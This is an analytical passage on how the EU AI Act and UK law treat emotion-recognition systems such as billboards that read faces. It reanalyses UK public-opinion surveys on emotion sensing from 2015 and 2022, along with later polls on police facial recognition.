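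For the Bahio poster, the outcome would again depend on whether briefly capturing a face counts as processing personal data. If it does, the AI Act applies; otherwise, the poster could fall outside both laws. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, currently support the first answer. They treat "intelligent billboards" that read customers' emotions as high-risk systems, without making this depend on whether the billboards identify anyone. But the guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so an operator could still contest the point in court.

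The Act's outright ban is narrower. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It protects job applicants as well as staff. The European Commission justifies the choice of these settings by citing the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and students. It interprets the exceptions strictly, so an employer may not monitor general stress levels on health grounds.

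The table shows how the Act treats several kinds of system on the Commission's reading, assuming that any biometric data involved are personal.

| System | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Camera that reads shop workers' moods | Banned |
| Camera or billboard that reads customers' moods | Allowed with notice, and high-risk |
| Camera that screens individual faces in a concert crowd for aggression | Allowed with notice, and high-risk |
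| Sensor that measures only the general noise and mood of a place | Outside the ban, and probably outside the definition of emotion recognition |
| Device that counts smiles and infers nothing from them | Not emotion recognition |
| Car camera that detects a sleepy driver | Not emotion recognition, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Software that infers mood from the content of typed text | Not emotion recognition, because it uses no biometric data |

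If Mothercare and Realeyes tried their project in an EU shop today, they could read customers' emotions after putting up a notice, but not shop assistants'. The ban leaves advertisers and retailers largely free to read customers' emotions, although these were the sectors outside McStay's consensus. An advertiser could still break the Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation, for instance with a billboard that made vulnerable people anxious in order to sell to them, but only if the billboard met every condition of those bans.

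The row on general mood matters for group privacy because the Act protects a group only when someone infers the emotions of individuals within it. A sensor that judged the mood of a whole railway platform, without inferring any one passenger's emotions, would probably fall outside these rules. A coffee chain could still use its readings to raise prices where commuters seemed gloomy.

### A notice on the door

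For systems that remain legal, the main duty now in force is to tell people about them. The European Commission's final *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* (2026) state that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. They require operators to inform everyone they expose to emotion recognition, including children, no later than the moment of first exposure. The method can vary. A game might show a message before it starts, while an exhibition that sorts visitors by age from their faces might put a notice at every entrance.

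This transparency duty comes close to the workshop's rule against covert sensing. An EU version of the Bahio poster that fell under the Act could no longer hide its cameras. But the duty does not require the operator to explain why it is reading emotions or to ask for consent. The European Commission also warns that a notice does not make an otherwise unlawful system lawful. A commuter who has to wait at that bus stop would know about the sensing but have little control over it, which falls short of what the campaigners wanted in 2016.

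The Act classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings stricter obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight. These were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, changed the timetable. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the new date for systems in this category is 2 December 2027, and that the transparency duty was not postponed. In December 2026, an EU billboard operator therefore needs a sign but does not yet have to meet the full high-risk requirements.

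The UK had already left the EU, so the AI Act does not govern a poster in London. UK law kept the GDPR's reliance on identification. In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office described emotion analysis as immature and warned organisations to assess its risks before using it, but the warning created no new legal duty. According to the Emotional AI Lab, McStay's research group at Bangor, he gave evidence in 2026 to all-party parliamentary groups on AI and on online safety, which are informal and cannot make law. The gap he described in 2020 appears to remain open in the UK.

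### Ubiquity by another route

McStay's sense of urgency came in large part from the industry's forecasts. Everyone with a commercial interest in profiling told him that machines would inevitably try to gauge emotions and that this would become widespread within five to ten years. In 2016 Gabi Zijderveld of Affectiva, a leading facial coding company, expected it to be ubiquitous in "maybe five years". Yoram Levanon of Beyond Verbal, which analysed voices, predicted that call centres and market research would use it within five to ten years, and that caring robots would follow. Du thought sensors would first shrink and then, after about twenty years, be embedded in everything people touch.

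Emotion-reading cameras had not become a normal part of daily life by 2021, the date Zijderveld had forecast. In 2022 Microsoft, whose Kinect sensors the Bahio poster had used, announced that it would withdraw emotion inference from its commercial face analysis service. Levanon's more modest forecast has fared better, since the European Commission now uses call centres as a standard example of emotion recognition. The Commission also states that people increasingly encounter emotion recognition without knowing it. It gives no figures, and its statement is evidence of growth but not of anything close to ubiquity.

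Software that responds to emotion in conversation did become common. The Emotional AI Lab notes that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and companion apps such as Replika, infer emotion from what people write and, increasingly, from their voices and images. In a guest post, McStay and Bakir described a collaboration between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Hume, an emotional AI company, as a sign that the two kinds of technology were merging. The firms were partly right that machines would soon respond to people's feelings, but many of those machines analyse words and don't need sensors.

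A chatbot provider can usually ask the account holder for consent, and the GDPR normally applies because the data are personal. The conditions that Killock and Gillula set in 2016 are therefore easier to meet with a chatbot than at a bus stop. But a chatbot that infers sadness only from typed words is not an emotion recognition system under the AI Act. The European Commission notes that the Act does not specifically class language-based companions as high-risk, though one that reads emotions from voice or video calls could qualify as high-risk.

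McStay and Bakir, in *Soft law for unintentional empathy* (2025), identify a related gap. Some newer systems avoid labels such as "angry" or "happy", so they fit the Act's concept of emotion recognition poorly. For example, the software in a hypothetical successor to the Bahio poster might learn which patterns of facial movement precede a purchase and adjust the advertisement accordingly, without naming a feeling. A regulator could argue that the software still infers emotions or intentions, but the operator would have a better defence than M&C Saatchi, whose software did name feelings.

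They propose soft law, meaning standards and guidance that carry no legal force by themselves. They argue that it can complement legislation where problems are subtle, where guidance has to anticipate new technology, and where developers need detailed recommendations. McStay has helped write some of it through the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards. Its standard IEEE 7014-2024 covers the ethics of "emulated empathy" in autonomous and intelligent systems, and Bangor University traces the working group's definition of that term to his research. McStay chaired the group that wrote a second document listed by the Emotional AI Lab, IEEE 7014.1-2026, on general-purpose AI that acts as a partner to its user.

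Standards can be more detailed than a statute and can be revised without new legislation. However, they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires companies to follow them. A firm that fears looking creepy has a reason to sign up, but the advertisers who saw nothing wrong with anonymous sensing in 2016 have much less reason to. McStay's *Emulated empathy* (2025) therefore argues for combining soft law with regulatory safeguards.

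## What the UK public said about emotion sensing

McStay's interviews and workshop covered people with a professional stake in emotional AI. To find out what the public thought, he commissioned the polling company ICM Unlimited, which surveyed 2,068 people online in November 2015. ICM weighted the sample to represent the UK by age, gender, social class and region, but left out Northern Ireland. The questions were part of an omnibus survey, which covers many unrelated subjects.

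McStay asked about five uses of emotion sensing:

- Companies search the pictures people post on social media for brand logos and facial expressions, to learn who uses a brand and how they feel.
- Outdoor advertisements scan onlookers' faces and change themselves if the reactions are not positive.
- Games companies track players' eyes, heart rates and breathing to make games more involving.
- Films on a phone or tablet read the viewer's face and adapt the story.
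- Phones with voice search pick up moods from how people speak, and react to them.

The outdoor advertisement is essentially the Bahio poster without the name. For each use, respondents chose one of four answers: they were not OK with it, they were OK with it if the data were anonymised and nobody could connect the data to them, they were OK with it even if companies linked the data to personal information, or they did not know.

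McStay found little difference between the five technologies and no noticeable difference by gender, class or region, but a large difference by age. The table gives the average across all five questions.

| Age group | People | Not OK | OK if anonymous | OK if identifiable | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 248 | 31.4% | 43.1% | 13.7% | 11.8% |
| 25–34 | 331 | 38.7% | 35.5% | 13.9% | 12.0% |
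| 35–44 | 393 | 48.6% | 29.0% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| 45–54 | 351 | 48.1% | 32.3% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| 55–64 | 310 | 62.0% | 25.2% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 65+ | 434 | 66.3% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| All | 2,068 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 8.3% | 10.4% |

### Checking the figures

The percentages are consistent with each other. Weighting each age group's "not OK" share by the size of the group gives:

(248 × 31.4 + 331 × 38.7 + 393 × 48.6 + 351 × 48.1 + 310 × 62.0 + 434 × 66.3) ÷ 2,067 = 50.6

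The divisor is 2,067 because weighting and rounding make the age groups add up to one person fewer than the full sample. The same calculation reproduces the overall figures for the other three answers.

The head counts in the 2020 paper do not match the four averages printed beside them. The counts are 1,028, 687, 163 and 190 people, or 49.7%, 33.2%, 7.9% and 9.2% of the sample of 2,068. The largest mismatch is for "OK if anonymous", where the average of 30.7% would be 635 people, 52 fewer than the paper prints. McStay's 2016 paper gives the same four counts for the outdoor advertising question alone, so the 2020 table appears to combine percentages from five questions with head counts from one.

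The slip affects none of his conclusions, and the 2016 figures allow the billboard to be compared with the other four examples. For the billboard, 34% of the youngest group and 61% of the oldest were not OK with it, a gap of 27 points. (The 2016 table labels the youngest group 16–24, but its text says 18–24 and the group has the same 248 members.) If the published averages count all five questions equally, the other four must average about 31% and 68%, a gap of 37 points. Part of the age difference may therefore come from familiarity with particular products, since people of any age walk past billboards but fewer pensioners play video games.

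McStay also wrote in 2020 that "over half" of UK citizens were not OK with emotion detection. The figure was 50.6%, and a random sample of this size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the result does not establish a majority and "about half" is a safer description.

### Whether the public shared the consensus

McStay concluded that the public as a whole did not share the weak consensus he had found between firms and campaigners. Those groups would accept emotion sensing under privacy-friendly conditions, while half the public rejected it under every condition the survey offered. He thought younger people might be closer to the consensus. Among 18–24s, 56.8% chose one of the two "OK" answers, which accepted some form of emotion sensing, compared with 39.0% of the whole sample and 25.7% of over-65s. But only 13.7% of 18–24s accepted emotion sensing that identified them.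 McStay therefore suggested that the young were open to new technology but still cared about privacy. He cited findings from the media regulator Ofcom that this generation was the least likely to have read terms and conditions thoroughly, yet the most likely to have made its social media settings more private.

The consensus was about control, but none of the four answer options mentioned consent. A woman who would let a game measure her pulse if it asked her first could not say so. She might have chosen "not OK", "OK if anonymous" or "don't know". Anonymity is a poor substitute for control, since a poster with hidden sensors can keep people anonymous without giving them any control. The young respondents' answers are compatible with the consensus but do not test it. McStay did present this part of his reading as speculation.

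The survey is better evidence on McStay's original question of whether anonymity removes the objection to reading people's feelings. For many respondents it did. If everyone who accepted identifiable sensing would also have accepted anonymous sensing, anonymity raised acceptance from 8.3% to 39.0%. But half the sample still refused, even though the anonymous option explicitly ruled out any link to an email address or phone number. The survey did not ask for their reasons. Some may have thought that companies should not read their feelings at all, which is close to McStay's own view, and others may have doubted the promise of anonymity, as Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group did.

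The public also seems not to have distinguished, as campaigners did, between devices that people choose to use and sensors that they merely pass. On the billboard question, 49.7% were not OK with emotion sensing, and the average for the other four questions must be about 50.8%. Respondents may really have been indifferent to the setting, or they may have repeated their answers because they saw the same four options five times in a row.

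### Short questions and no background

The survey gave respondents only two to four sentences about the technology in each question. McStay considered this acceptable because he wanted ordinary people's reactions to plainly stated propositions. Because the survey was online, respondents also had no interviewer to please, but nobody could tell whether they were paying attention.

The brevity of the questions could have pushed the results in either direction. The billboard question said that cameras "scan onlookers' faces to work out our emotions", without mentioning that the system McStay had studied used only three labels and stored no images. Respondents who imagined a more powerful system may have objected to capabilities it did not have. The wording also assumed that software can work out emotions, and people who knew how often it misreads faces might have objected more. The answers covered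 only data collection, so respondents who disliked the advertisement's attempt to influence them could say so only by objecting to data collection.

Researchers at McStay's Emotional AI Lab later gave participants more context. *On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) describes ten focus groups they held in 2021 with 46 people. A moderator led each group through a fictional story in which emotion profiling was used in a bus station, a hire car, a child's toy and other everyday settings. For most of these, participants saw a fairly good outcome and a less good one before discussing the benefits and harms.

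The extra information left participants with mixed feelings more than outright acceptance or rejection. They liked content that was fun, relevant or helpful, but many disliked the profiling that produced it. One participant, Theo, who knew about emotion profiling from a previous job, said, "It's a human emotion. We own it." Bakir, Laffer and McStay's *Human first please* (2023), which also draws on 46 adults and the same storytelling method, lists "resignation" among its main themes, alongside "usefulness". People who answer "OK" in a survey may therefore sometimes do so because they see no point in objecting.

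### Age or generation

McStay expected antagonism towards emotional AI to decline in future decades. He noted that the most accepting group was born between 1991 and 1997, as the web became a mass medium, and saw no obvious reason for its acceptance to fall as people used more networked devices.

That depends on the difference being generational, with people keeping the attitudes they grew up with. People may instead become warier as they get older, perhaps because they acquire children, savings or a reputation to protect. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. In November 2015, everyone aged 20 had been born around 1995 and everyone aged 70 around 1945, so the two groups differed in both age and generation.

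The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If age explains all the differences between age groups, and the age bands stay the same size, the "not OK" share stays at 50.6%. If generation explains them all, the share falls to about 45% over ten years, assuming also that each group keeps its 2015 views as it moves into the next band and that new 18–24s think as 18–24s did in 2015. Even in the case most favourable to McStay's forecast, opposition would decline slowly, and a scandal or a popular product could easily outweigh the decline by shifting opinion in every age group at once.

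McStay's expectation is still a conjecture, and asking the same questions again would help a great deal in testing it. People who were 18–24 in 2015 are now roughly 29 to 35. Pollsters could compare their answers now with the answers their generation gave in 2015, and with the answers people aged 29 to 35 gave that year.

### The 2022 survey

The lab's later surveys used different questions. In February 2020, ICM surveyed 1,000 UK parents for McStay and Rosner about toys that respond to children's emotions. *Emotional artificial intelligence in children's toys and devices* (McStay and Rosner, 2021) described the parents' attitudes as ambivalent.

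ICM ran a broader online survey of UK adults from 29 June to 1 July 2022, and by coincidence the sample was again 2,068. McStay, Bakir and colleagues (2023) report in *Emotional AI Survey, UK* that the survey had 38 questions about ten uses of emotional AI, including policing, transport, education and political campaigning. An introduction described the subject as technologies that try to measure and understand emotions, and gave examples such as facial expression, voice and heart rate. Respondents then said how strongly they agreed or disagreed with positive and negative statements about each use.

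A majority of respondents were uncomfortable with most of the ten uses. Bakir and colleagues analyse two of the uses in detail. Opinion was split on a toy that interprets emotion in a child's tone of voice and adapts its play or tries to cheer the child up, with 38% comfortable, 34% uncomfortable and 28% unsure. When asked about the use of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people) and automated social media accounts to promote political and social causes, 19% were comfortable and 59% were uncomfortable.

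| 2022 response | 18–24 | 25–34 | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55–64 | 65–74 | 75+ | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with the toy | 44% | 48% | 41% | 37% | 30% | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Concerned about what the toy tells the child | 68% | 64% | 63% | 51% | 65% | 69% | 68% | 63% |
| Concerned about where the toy's emotion data go | 67% | 68% | 65% | 60% | 70% | 76% | 79% | 68% |
| Comfortable with deepfakes and bots for causes | 29% | 34% | 24% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 19% |

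The toy question is the closer match to the 2015 survey because it describes a machine inferring feelings from a voice, while the deepfake question describes only content designed to provoke emotion. Still, the 34% who were uncomfortable with the toy and the 50.6% who were "not OK" seven years earlier don't show that opposition had fallen, because the scales were different and the positive statement about the toy invited people to agree that it "sounds like fun". Bakir and colleagues acknowledge that the toy statements each combined several concerns, and that the phrase "digital manipulation tools" may have made the deepfake question sound worse than they intended.

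Younger adults were again more comfortable, as they had been in two earlier surveys that Bakir and colleagues cite. But two thirds of 18–24s were worried about where the toy's data would go, and that age group was as concerned as the over-75s about what the toy might tell a child. This fits McStay's view that people can be open to new technology and still care about privacy.

In both questions about comfort, the most accepting group was now 25–34, which included most of the people who had been 18–24 in 2015. A generational effect would produce that pattern, but the evidence is weak because the group's lead over the 18–24s was only four or five points, which is within sampling error if the groups were about as large as in 2015. The focus groups offer a hint of a life-stage effect instead. Older participants were particularly alert to the ways a toy could manipulate anxious parents, and Bakir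 and colleagues suggest that this may come from the participants' own experience as parents. If so, today's young adults could become just as wary when they have children.

The survey was part of a UK–Japanese project on emotional AI in cities. The project's final report, *Can we live well with Emotional AI? It depends*, is listed under 2024 in the Emotional AI Lab's *Outputs*.

### Policing reverses the age pattern

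The lab's 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence, Policing and Ethics* comes from a project on software that predicts crime and software that identifies faces, as Bangor University's *AI Ethics & Policing in North Wales* explains. The face software either compares a picture with police custody images or checks passers-by against a watch-list. Identifying faces is hard biometrics, so the results provide little direct evidence about emotion sensing, but they help to explain the 2015 age pattern.

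In *Public Perceptions Of The Use Of 'AI' Technologies In Policing*, Feilzer and Loftus (2024) reported results from the project's representative national survey of 2,155 people. Approval of the technologies rose with age almost without exception, the reverse of what McStay had found for commercial emotion sensing. It seems likely that people judge who is using a system and what for, and that older respondents were readier to accept surveillance by the police than by advertisers and games companies. A general suspicion of new technology among older people cannot explain both results.

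Privacy concerns also differed by ethnicity. Comparing pictures with stored images raised privacy concerns for 38% of white respondents and 51% of others. For live scanning of passers-by, the figures were 48% and 62%. McStay broke down his 2015 survey results by gender, age, class and region but not by ethnicity, so they could not have shown a similar division.

In focus groups with 23 people in North Wales, many participants preferred surveillance to be invisible and were more comfortable with mass scanning than with an officer checking one person's face. This conflicted with McStay's workshop, which had ruled out covert sensing, and with his view that crowds need privacy protection as well as individuals. The participants were thinking about safety, however, and might have felt differently about hidden cameras used to sell products.

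Polls from outside the lab also found support for police face recognition. In January 2025, the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing in England and Wales, commissioned a survey there. The report, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, found that a majority supported the technology, though concerns remained about privacy, misuse and false identification. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, a poll of 970 adults in England and Wales on 5 February 2026, also found support for face recognition, but scepticism about AI chatbots.

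Neither poll included a question about emotions, and the ten-year gap rules out a close comparison with the 2015 results. Still, most people accepted police cameras that identify individuals, while in 2015 only 41% accepted a billboard that read faces to improve an advertisement, even though they could accept it on condition of anonymity. The public seems to care about a system's purpose at least as much as about whether it identifies anyone.
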